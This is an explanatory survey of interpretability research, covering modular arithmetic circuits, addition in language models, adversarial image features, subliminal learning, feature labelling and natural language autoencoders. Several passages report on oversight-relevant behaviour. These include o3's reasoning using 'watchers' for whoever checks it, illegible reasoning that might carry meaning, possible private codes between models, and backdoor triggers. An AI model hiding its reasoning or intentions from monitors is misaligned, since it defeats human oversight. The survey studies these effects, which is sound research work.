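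The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication of its size. It learns to place each number on five circles. We can think of each circle as having 113 evenly spaced positions, with the number n placed k × n steps around from position zero. The multiplier k is different for each circle: 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52.

On the circle with k = 14, adding two numbers amounts to adding their angles. The number 70 is at position 76, because 14 × 70 is eight full turns plus 76. The number 60 is at position 49. These positions add up to 125, which is one full turn plus 12. The answer, 17, is also at position 12, because 14 × 17 is two full turns plus 12.

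The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which say how far across and how far up the point is. It can't get the cosine of a combined angle by adding two cosines, but it can use a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

Position 76 is at 242 degrees and position 49 is at 156 degrees. The formula gives (−0.47 × −0.91) − (−0.88 × 0.41), or about 0.79. This is the cosine of 38 degrees, the angle of position 12. A similar formula gives the sine.

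The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the combined angle. An answer at the right angle scores 1, and one on the opposite side of the circle scores −1. On this circle 17 scores 1 and 25, at the next position, scores 0.998, so the circle hardly distinguishes them. On the circle with k = 35, however, 25 is almost opposite 17 and scores −0.99. Only 17 scores 1 on all five circles. If the circles count equally, its total is 5, while 25 has about 1.4 and the next-highest totals, for 1 and 33, are about 2.6.

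A formula with these five waves accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the predictions improved, so the part the formula left out seems to have been mostly noise. Removing any one of the five waves from the network's scores made the predictions much worse.

Nobody adds numbers this way, but every step is familiar to someone who knows Fourier analysis, which describes patterns as sums of waves. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, points out that the researchers could decode the network only because they recognised this structure. The network shows that a method can be strange yet completely understandable. It is weaker evidence that people could understand a method built from mathematics that nobody has invented, because the same researchers might have seen no pattern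 in it.

### Multiplication, and another way to add

Similar networks can learn to multiply modulo a prime number. Their method looked much less orderly in earlier analyses, which found that it used all the possible frequencies instead of a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this apparent disorder came from using the kind of Fourier analysis that suits addition. With the kind that suits multiplication, only a few frequencies appear and the method is easy to follow.

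The network turns multiplication into addition by using exponents. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, including 2 (3²) and 6 (3³). To multiply 2 by 6, we can add the exponents to get 3⁵, or 243, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7, just as 2 × 6 = 12 does. Once the network has the exponents, it can add them on circles as before. The network had looked uninterpretable only because researchers were using the wrong tool.

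Networks can also learn different methods for the same task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. Some placed the numbers on circles and added their angles, which the paper calls the Clock method. Others, built with a simplified form of attention (the mechanism that moves information between tokens), also placed the numbers on circles but took the midpoint between the two points.

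A clock face shows how this second method, called Pizza, works. The pairs 11 and 1, 10 and 2, and 8 and 4 all add up to 12, and the midpoint of each pair lies on the vertical line through 12 and 6. Pairs that add up to 1 o'clock, such as 11 and 2, have midpoints on a slightly tilted line, and every other answer has its own line. The network can find the answer by checking which line the midpoint is closest to. The method fails for opposite pairs such as 9 and 3, whose midpoint is the centre of the clock, where all the lines cross. The network compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on another. In one Pizza network, keeping only one circle gave 33 per cent accuracy, and keeping three gave 91 per cent.

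Zhong and colleagues also found networks that used neither method, some of which didn't arrange the numbers in circles at all. Understanding one network therefore doesn't guarantee that we understand another that gives the same answers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the different methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. If so, knowing that algorithm would help a person understand a new network, but they would still need to work out the details.

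### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic while learning to predict text, and some also use circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models with six to eight billion parameters add numbers from 0 to 99. The models represent each number by its position along a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The line and a circle together form a helix. For example, 36 and 46 are at the same point on the circle that repeats every 10 because they have the same last digit, but 46 is one turn further along the helix.

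To test whether the model GPT-J uses this helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its activity for that number with the helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score 86 per cent as much as inserting the model's real activity for the right number did. For a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions, the figure was 74 per cent.

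They concluded that the model adds by rotating the helices, as the Clock networks do, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers. The helix did worse than the statistical summary on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the models' representations of numbers probably have structure that the helix doesn't capture.

A model's method can also be more ordinary than its representations suggest. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does this even though it arranges the months in a circle, where rotating halfway round would give the same answer. It uses the same 28 neurons for this kind of addition across several tasks, and the neurons' circles repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, not every 12.

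*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The method, from the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, replaces part of the model with a trained substitute that uses a large dictionary of features instead of neurons. Researchers can then follow which features influence which others. Anything the features fail to reproduce goes into error terms, which nobody can interpret.

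The trace shows two paths working in parallel. One adds approximate values, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, its answer was the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. It had probably learned this explanation from human-written text, while it learned its actual method separately, through training on prediction. So asking a model is not a reliable way to learn its method, even when that method is simple enough for a person to use.

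The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active in places where addition isn't obvious. For instance, it helps the model predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes count up from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is strong evidence that the feature's label is right, because the replacement had the effect the label implies, even in a very different setting.

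The features for digits are probably not just a product of the replacement model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found similar ones for the last digit and the tens digit directly in the neurons of a Llama model. But the trace may misrepresent how the features work together, because it makes addition look like a table of memorised results. An update on Anthropic's research site, Transformer Circuits Thread, says this description "misses key structure in the model" and mentions evidence that models do arithmetic with geometric representations. A dictionary built from straight directions might cut a smooth helix into many separate pieces, which would look like entries in a table.

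### The unexplained remainder

Lindsey and colleagues judged that they got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Shi and colleagues still give this figure in their September 2026 survey. Lindsey and colleagues drew their published examples from the successful quarter and call them a biased sample. They add that even these accounts capture only a small fraction of what the model does. We therefore can't infer from the examples how often humans can understand a model's methods.

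A second measure is how much of a trace runs through the error terms. In an 18-layer test model with a dictionary of 10 million features, the share was 39 per cent. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports scores that imply about 20 per cent for two small open models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The models differ, so the lower figure doesn't show that the gap is closing for large models. These traces also copy the model's attention patterns without explaining them, so the figures leave out how the model selects which earlier words to use.

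Sparse autoencoders also leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and the usual measure can make that part look tiny. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a dictionary for the model Qwen-2.5-7B accounted for 99.96 per cent of the variation in its activity. But nearly all of that variation was along a single direction, caused by a few enormous values that serve mainly to attract attention to certain tokens. All the other directions together made up about 0.1 per cent of the variation, and the dictionary missed a third of that 0.1 per cent. Across the models they tested, their standard dictionaries missed between 12 and 33 per cent of the variation outside the dominant direction.

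Part of this remainder came from the training method. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the dictionary and added it back afterwards, the error in the other directions fell by about a third for Qwen. It fell by less than 5 per cent for the other models they tested, so most of the remainder in those models must have other causes.

Larger dictionaries miss less, but the gains shrink. Shi and colleagues cite a formula fitted to dictionaries for one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, in which the unexplained share of the variation is

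0.186 + 2.708 × d^(−0.317)

where d is the number of entries. With about 16,000 entries, the formula gives 31 per cent. With about a million, it gives 22 per cent. It never falls below 18.6 per cent, however large the dictionary. That limit is an extrapolation beyond the dictionaries that researchers have trained, and another method might do better.

Some of the remainder may be noise with no structure to find. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained dictionaries on random numbers. Doubling the dictionary's size reduced the error by only about 3 per cent, compared with about 16 per cent on real activity from GPT-2. If part of a model's activity is noise, larger dictionaries will hardly reduce the error from that part.

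Dictionaries also miss things that people understand. Researchers trained a model on the moves of chess games, then checked its activity for facts about the board that they had chosen in advance. Probes for these facts scored 0.98 out of 1, so the activity did contain the information, but individual features from the best dictionaries scored only 0.48. If nobody had known what to look for, the information the dictionaries missed could have been mistaken for evidence of alien concepts.

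The size of a remainder is also a poor guide to its importance. Removing what the formula left out improved the predictions of the network that added modulo 113, but removing the dictionary's error terms severely disrupted the small language model Pythia-70M. A small part of the activity can have a large effect. In Anthropic's study of the representations a model is ready to put into words, one component made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in the activity for a concept. Swapping that component for another concept's brought the other concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when all the rest was swapped instead.

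To make a good case that a remainder contained an alien concept, researchers would need to isolate a part that reliably changed the model's behaviour, find it again with different tools, and still be unable to explain it after a serious attempt. Even then, a method they hadn't tried might explain it, as the right transform did for the multiplication networks.

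## Patterns that models use and people cannot see

Researchers can sometimes show, without looking inside a network, that it uses information people miss. If a network learns something from material in which people can find nothing relevant, the material must contain a pattern that the network can use and people can't see.

### Invisible patterns in photographs

Barely noticeable changes to an image can fool a classifier, as when networks mistook an apple for a toaster. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many such mistakes come from real patterns in photographs, whereas researchers had tended to treat them as flaws in the networks.

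In one experiment, researchers slightly changed a photograph of a dog, for example, until a trained classifier called it a cat, and then labelled it "cat". They did the same for a whole collection, which to a person looked like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. Then they trained a new classifier on this collection alone and tested it on normal photographs.

One version used random wrong labels, so what a person could see in a photograph gave almost no clue to its label. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the new classifier was right 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for normal training. In a harder version, every category had its own fixed wrong label, so all the dogs might be labelled "cat". A classifier that learned from the visible dogs would then label normal photographs of dogs as cats and get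 nearly everything wrong, but the new classifier got 43.7 per cent right.

So the invisible changes must have carried information about real cats. An idealised example shows how they could. Each photograph in this set consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose every number is on average 0.05 standard deviations above the midpoint for cats and 0.05 below it for dogs, and the numbers vary independently. A guess based on any one number would be right only 52 per cent of the time, but a guess based on their sum would be right about 99.7 per cent of the time. If someone raised every number in a dog photograph by a tenth of a standard deviation, the sum would become typical of a cat, although the picture would look almost the same. A classifier trained on such altered dogs would learn that a high sum means "cat", which also holds for unaltered photographs.

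Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the right label, and robust if it still does after the most damaging small change an attacker could make. The total in the example is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only right answers, so it does not favor ears and tails over a total like this.

Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images altered to fool one particular network. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the same kind of alteration. This is some evidence that networks can converge on distinctions that people don't use.

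### What the image patterns are

Some attacks exploit a quirk of one network rather than a pattern in the photographs. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, replicated the relabelling experiment and also looked for these quirks by comparing a network with four others that differed only in their random starting values. When they designed attacks to fool one network and not the others, randomly flipping, cropping, rotating or recolouring the image restored the right answer about 86 per cent of the time. Ordinary attacks still worked 95 per cent of the time after the same treatment. Attacks that made very small changes to the image often relied on quirks, while those that made larger changes mostly used patterns in the data.

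Even a real pattern may be useful for only one task. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made images that contained only the invisible patterns and trained networks on them in several ways. Networks trained to name the objects did 65 per cent as well as with normal images. Networks trained to remove noise from the images learned representations that were only 14 per cent as good for classifying them. With images that contained only the robust features, the figures were 88 and 86 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that the invisible patterns are shortcuts. However, they had extracted the patterns from networks trained to name objects, so networks trained in other ways might have other invisible patterns.

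The patterns may also come from familiar concepts. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of these features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Superposition could also be involved, because when features' directions overlap, many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large push towards the wrong answer. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested this in small artificial networks in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025). As the networks' arrangements of features became more alike, the share of successful attacks on one network that also fooled another rose from 5 to 98 per cent. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found about twice as much interference between features in ordinary networks as in networks that resist attacks.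 On this account, an altered image activates ordinary features in combinations that never occur naturally, and there may be no unfamiliar concept to find. Stevinson and colleagues present it as adding to the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues, not replacing it.

The changes also affect people, but very slightly. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two nearly identical versions of a photograph, such as one of an omelette, and asked them to choose the more cat-like version, with no time limit. They had altered one version to make networks classify it as a cat and the other to make them classify it as a truck. Even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, people's choices matched the networks' 52 per cent of the time. The choices of a network not used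 to make the images matched 85.3 per cent of the time.

The effect on people was tiny but consistent across almost 400 participants, and their choices changed when the question was about trucks instead of cats. Earlier studies, which used more obvious alterations, had conflicting results. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often anticipate a machine's wrong label. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and machines fell almost to chance after controlling for factors such as the choice of images and the answer options.

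These patterns don't seem to be concepts in any rich sense. The total in the cat example sorts photographs well, but we learn nothing else about cats from it. It's also easy to understand. People can't see it because they can't add up 3,072 numbers at a glance, but a computer could do that for them.

### Subliminal learning

Language models can also pick up a preference from lists of numbers. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format, then trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent afterwards, although it had never seen the instruction about owls.

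The effect depends on the two models having the same starting point. When a teacher based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the numbers, a student based on Alibaba's Qwen did not acquire the preference. If the numbers had contained a coded message about owls that any clever reader could work out, changing the student should have mattered much less.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified case in which a teacher and a student start with identical parameters. The teacher takes one small training step towards some trait, and the student then takes one small step towards copying the teacher's outputs on any material. The student's step cannot move it away from the trait and will usually move it closer.

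To see why, let Δ be the change in the teacher's parameters, and let J be a table of how much each output on the unrelated material changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs shift by JΔ. If the student reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its own parameters change in proportion to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two changes is then proportional to

Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

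which is never negative. A student with different starting parameters would have a different table, K, and the overlap Δ · KᵀJΔ could be positive or negative.

For instance, suppose the teacher and student start as copies of a tiny network with two parameters, u and v, both set to 0. The network's preference for owls is u + v, and the number it outputs is u. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises both parameters to 0.1, so its preference becomes 0.2 and its output becomes 0.1. The student learns to output 0.1 by raising u to 0.1, which also raises its preference for owls to 0.1, half the teacher's. In a different network, the preference for owls might be v − u, and learning to output 0.1 would lower it.

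The theorem covers only one small step, and it gives the direction of the change but not its size. In language models the effect is less dependable. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it in open models only with LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by learning a small correction to the original parameters. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the opening instructions. One student named the wolf 50.4 per cent of the time when its instructions called it Qwen, as they had during training, but 12.9 per cent with no instructions. The original model's rate was 8.9 per cent. OpenAI doesn't publish how it trains models for customers, so nobody outside the company can check whether the strong results with its models have the same cause.

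### What the numbers transmit

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced most of the effect to a single direction in the models' activity. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activity in one direction while it writes numbers, and training on those numbers shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher, the student acquired almost none of the trait. They could also predict which animal preferences would transfer. If adding an animal's direction to the original model didn't make it favour that animal, training on the numbers usually didn't either.

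The direction makes the model talk about cats and also slightly changes which numbers it writes. Filtering removes every mention of cats but leaves the changes to the numbers, and the student can reproduce these by learning the same direction. Students learned even random directions, which had no recognisable trait.

A single direction doesn't account for everything, however. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters and then trained a student on its answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent, compared with 95.2 per cent for the teacher. The best single direction they could find raised it to only 48.8 per cent. For counts from 11 to 15, which were outside the teacher's training range, the student was right 11.1 per cent of the time, but using that direction never produced a right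 answer.

They also gave a teacher an arbitrary rule, to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained only on numbers the teacher generated answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with a female name and for none of the others. These students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token. A student that saw only the finished numbers needed about 50 times as many examples to show even a weaker effect.

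A student model can pick up a related trait more strongly than the one its teacher was given. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that numbers from a teacher told to love emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, and in 508 of those, a trait from the same group did, such as another colour of similar hue. The student's new preference therefore follows the ordinary relations between concepts, even though the numbers mean nothing to a reader.

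Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, identified the hidden pattern in one setting. They had a student write invented words or numbers while a judge with a favourite animal scored them. The student saw only the scores, but in 17 of the 46 usable set-ups its preferences moved very slightly but detectably towards the judge's animal. The judges favoured invented words that shared letters with the animal's name, and each animal also gave them a slight bias towards larger or smaller numbers. Most of the number biases remained when the judge was told to hate the animal, so these biases came mainly from the animal's name appearing in the instructions. A person could learn these patterns quickly, and they have more to do with spelling and chance associations than with the animals themselves.

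In these experiments, the trait is usually an ordinary concept. The pattern that transmits it is a statistical trace of how one network connects that concept to unrelated outputs, so even a person who could see the pattern perfectly would learn nothing new about owls.

### Why a shared starting model counts against convergence

If the pattern in the numbers reflected something about the world, any capable learner should be able to use it, just as image networks of several designs could use the patterns in photographs. Subliminal learning mostly fails this test. Dubiński and colleagues trained a student from Nvidia's Nemotron family on the answers of a Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters. The student scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for a student trained on an ordinary Qwen model's answers. Direct training raised Nemotron's score to 80.9 per cent, so it was capable of learning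 the task.

Blank and colleagues found the same separation inside the models. Adding a model's own direction for a trait helped it predict numbers it had written under that trait. But adding directions from OLMo, another open model, made OLMo worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written under the same traits. Both models represent cats, and both could represent them as more like dogs than lorries, but they connect cats to numbers in different ways.

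This counts against the strong claim that capable models converge on the same complete representation. It's weaker evidence against the claim that they converge on the same concepts, because nothing in the world links cats to particular numbers, so the training data wouldn't lead two models to learn the same link. The difference would still matter to someone who studies a model's internals, because a direction can have many side effects that are peculiar to one model, and a person who understood its main meaning perfectly might fail to predict them.

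### Strange words in written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers often train them by rewarding correct final answers, which does little to keep the reasoning readable. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3, in its reasoning, used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "illusions", "vantage" and "watchers" unusually often, and in sentences where their dictionary meanings didn't fit.

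Some of these words seem to have a meaning that readers can work out. "Watchers", for example, seems to refer to whoever might be checking the model's behaviour, which is a familiar concept with an unusual name, like slang. "Overshadow" and "illusions" are harder to interpret, because the model sometimes repeats them in strings that seem meaningless.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) tested whether unreadable reasoning helps models to answer questions. Most of the 14 reasoning models tested, with Anthropic's Claude models as the exception, wrote some passages that were hard to follow and then gave readable final answers. When Jose made a model answer using only the readable parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53 per cent, which suggests that the unreadable parts helped the model answer. But when models tried the same question many times,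 their less readable attempts were no more or less likely to be right.

The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because cutting out passages leaves gaps in the reasoning, and a model may do badly with gaps even if the missing words meant very little. The strange words could also be a by-product of training. Rewarding a successful attempt makes everything in it more likely, including words that contributed nothing, so a useless habit can spread if it happens to appear in enough correct answers.

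A better test would be to replace each strange passage with a plain paraphrase and let the model continue. If the model stayed as accurate, the passage either had a meaning people can express or contained nothing that mattered. If only the original wording worked, even after careful attempts at a paraphrase, the words might be affecting the model the way the owl numbers do. A second model with a different starting point could then continue from the same text. If the text helped that model too, it would be more likely to contain something people had missed.

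## Naming learned features in human words

Unlike a model's written reasoning, the features inside a network come with no words to paraphrase, so researchers have to name them. Most claims about what a feature represents depend on a short label that a person or another model wrote after looking at examples.

### How a feature gets its label

To name a feature, a researcher runs a large collection of text through the network and records how strongly the feature responds to each token. A person or a language model then labels the feature with a phrase describing what the passages with the strongest responses have in common. A second reader, usually also a language model, sees only this label and some new passages, and predicts where the feature will be active. The label's score measures how well these predictions match the feature's actual activity. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders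 Identify Without Explaining* (2026), this scoring is the slowest stage and the one where the process becomes less reliable.

Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens out of a million. It is most active on contracts and court judgments, so researchers label it "legal text". The label fits 10,000 of the million tokens, and the feature is active on 800 of those. The label therefore fits 80 per cent of the tokens that activate the feature, but only 8 per cent of legal tokens activate it. Perhaps the feature responds to words that impose a duty, such as "shall". That would explain why it is inactive on most legal text, and why the other 200 active tokens come from texts such as the rules of board games.

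The choice of test passages determines whether the score reveals this mistake. On ordinary text, the correlation between the label's predictions and the feature's activity would be only about 0.25. But active tokens are so rare that researchers often add extra ones to the test. If a test used 100 active tokens and 100 inactive ones, the label would fit about 80 of the active tokens and only one of the inactive ones, and the correlation would rise to about 0.8. Exposing the mistake would require many legal passages that don't activate the feature, but a random sample of inactive text contains very few.

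### Tests of automatic labels

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that annotators' labels for one direction in BERT changed with the collection of text. They point out that each collection covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, so the strongest examples in it can seem to share a simple theme even when the direction encodes something more complicated.

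Two years later, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the whole process in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 wrote a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019, and then used the label to predict the neuron's activity on a mixture of strongly activating and random passages. More than 1,000 labels, or roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8 out of 1, but most scored poorly. No short phrase fits a neuron that responds to several ordinary features, so the low scores aren't evidence of anything alien.

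Even high-scoring labels were less accurate than their scores suggested. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested whether a neuron was active on all the text its label described and on no other text. They also changed the neuron's activity to see whether this affected how the model handled the concept in the label. Even the most confident labels had high error rates, and the interventions had little or none of the effect the labels implied. A concept may be spread over many neurons, so changing one might do nothing even if its label is accurate. Still, anyone who used these labels to predict the effects of an intervention would usually have been wrong.

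An explanation can also look convincing when the network has learned nothing. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) describes a 2018 discovery about heat maps, which show how much each pixel of an image contributes to a network's answer. When researchers replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, the heat maps looked virtually the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues report a similar problem with labels. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random parameters, and the resulting features scored about as well on automatic labelling as features from trained models.

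Labels for the features of a random network can be accurate. Such a network still carries information about the word it has just read, so a dictionary could contain a feature that is active on the word "river", and the label "river" would predict very well when it is active. But the feature would come from the input, not from anything the network had learned. A good score is therefore evidence of a learned feature only if it beats the score for a random network, or if the label describes something that a random network would not encode.

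The gap between predicting a feature's activity and predicting its effects remains in more recent work. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and colleagues on models trained on formal languages (artificial languages with exact rules). Some dictionary features in these models matched properties that people could easily interpret, but changing those features had little effect on the models' computation.

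### Coining words for a model's concepts

One response is to stop borrowing human words for learned features. Hewitt and colleagues argue that researchers want to find human-like concepts in networks, and that familiar labels encourage them to believe they have found them. Their example is OpenAI's 2017 "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. They would call its concept sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet identified.

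As Hewitt and colleagues accept, being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. They also accept that any concept may be describable at length in existing words, but they argue that long descriptions are awkward to use and combine. Someone who had no word for a house would find it hard to talk about houseboats and courthouses. This is a good reason to coin words for unnamed concepts, but it doesn't suggest that any concept is beyond human comprehension.

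To teach a model a new word, researchers add it to the vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it. The training examples might consist of the request "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank, followed by answers one sentence long. Hewitt and colleagues also used this method to study a model's standards. They had Gemma, a small open model from Google, score its own answers, and trained a word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for answers that were extremely good in this sense, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for answers that were extremely not good. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, Gemma refused to give one, and refusals were often among its lowest-scoring answers.

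*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* describes the first machine-only synonym, which came from a model's own explanation of a coined word. Gemma had learned a word that made it answer in a single sentence. When the researchers asked it for synonyms, one of its suggestions was "lack". They then asked the ordinary model for "a lack answer", and the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4.

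The researchers then tested seven coined words, including ones for short answers, flattery and wrong answers. They measured how far each word moved Gemma from its usual behaviour towards the behaviour in the training examples. On average, the coined words moved it 92 per cent of the way. A stronger model also wrote a longer English description of each word, based on Gemma's answers to a questionnaire about it. These descriptions moved Gemma 83 per cent of the way, and the best single synonyms 39 per cent. English therefore did nearly as well as the coined words, at least when it wasn't restricted to one word. But people had chosen all seven concepts, so this doesn't show how well English would do for concepts that people lack.

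Some of the odd synonyms may be traces of where training started rather than signs of an unfamiliar concept. The training for four of the seven words started from the numbers for "single". Gemma's synonyms for the flattery word included "unmatched", "unrivaled" and "unique", and its synonyms for a word that made it overuse "like" were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". "Lack" is harder to explain this way, but people who know what it does can easily remember that a "lack answer" is a short one.

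Another coined word stood for something that would be much harder to describe. Its training examples were answers that Gemini rated as more probable than a reference answer. When the researchers used the word in a request, Gemma produced such an answer 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when they gave it five examples instead. A person could use this word successfully without knowing what makes one answer more probable than another.

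### Translating activity into English

A natural language autoencoder describes the whole of a model's activity at one token, instead of labelling features one at a time. One language model turns the activity into a few paragraphs of English, and a second turns the English back into activity. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained the two models together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. They measured their success by the fraction of the variation that the reconstruction captures:

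1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − m|²)

Here h is the original activity, ĥ is the reconstruction, and m is the average activity over many texts. The result is 0 if the description is no more useful than always guessing the average, and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. For three of Anthropic's Claude models, the result reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This suggests that English can express most of the variation in a model's activity, but the training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so the text could in principle be a private code between the two models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, which alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. In early experiments without this step, some descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. The models can evidently pass on the information without readable English, and they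 may need initial training like this to use it.

The finished systems showed little sign of a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, changing the order of their points, or translating them into French lowered the scores only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in what the descriptions mean.

They also tested whether the descriptions predict effects on the model's output. When Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", it usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activity at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, replaced related words such as "carrots", and converted the original and edited descriptions back into activity. They added the difference to the model's activity. This worked about half the time, and the most common new endings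 were "mouse" and "house".

But the descriptions often contain false details. One description of activity from a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more often true than claims about specifics, and claims that appeared at several nearby tokens were more reliable. Removing a true claim tended to damage the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but not consistently enough to tell which individual claims were true.

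A description can also identify a pattern of activity without capturing much of what the pattern encodes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions identified the right pattern among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Picking one item out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, so a description of the topic and the type of text might be enough. Simple probes classified the same activity better than Chalnev's system did. Chalnev concluded that the result mostly showed that the system could convert activity to text and back, not that its descriptions were good.

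Even so, the descriptions can bring out distinctions that a model doesn't readily report. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with hidden attributes, such as the native language of people who had written essays in English. The researchers asked the open model Qwen3-8B to identify the attribute, either from the text itself or from descriptions of its own activity at four to eight places in the text. The model was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question they tried. Its activity contained distinctions that it couldn't or wouldn't report when asked, though people already have names for them.

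The method may also make unfamiliar activity look familiar. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied it to combinations of activity based on analogies, in the style of "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The descriptions mostly named the expected answer and rarely mentioned the subtracted word. That is correct if the combination represents "queen" in the model. But a system that always gave the nearest familiar word would produce the same description even if the combination represented something slightly different.

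The 20 to 40 per cent of the variation that the reconstructions miss could contain noise, details that didn't fit into the description, or information that English can't express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think some information may be "unverbalizable". They mention models trained to misbehave in response to a secret trigger. Such a model may be unable to state its trigger even when other methods can detect it. But the trigger could be an ordinary phrase that anyone would understand.

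### What a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measures the connection between activity and words more directly. A small change to the activity h at one layer changes the activity at the last layer by roughly J times as much, where J is a table of numbers. The researchers average J over 1,000 texts, so that it captures the activity's general tendency to lead to certain words and not its use in one particular text. They then calculate

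scores = W × J × h

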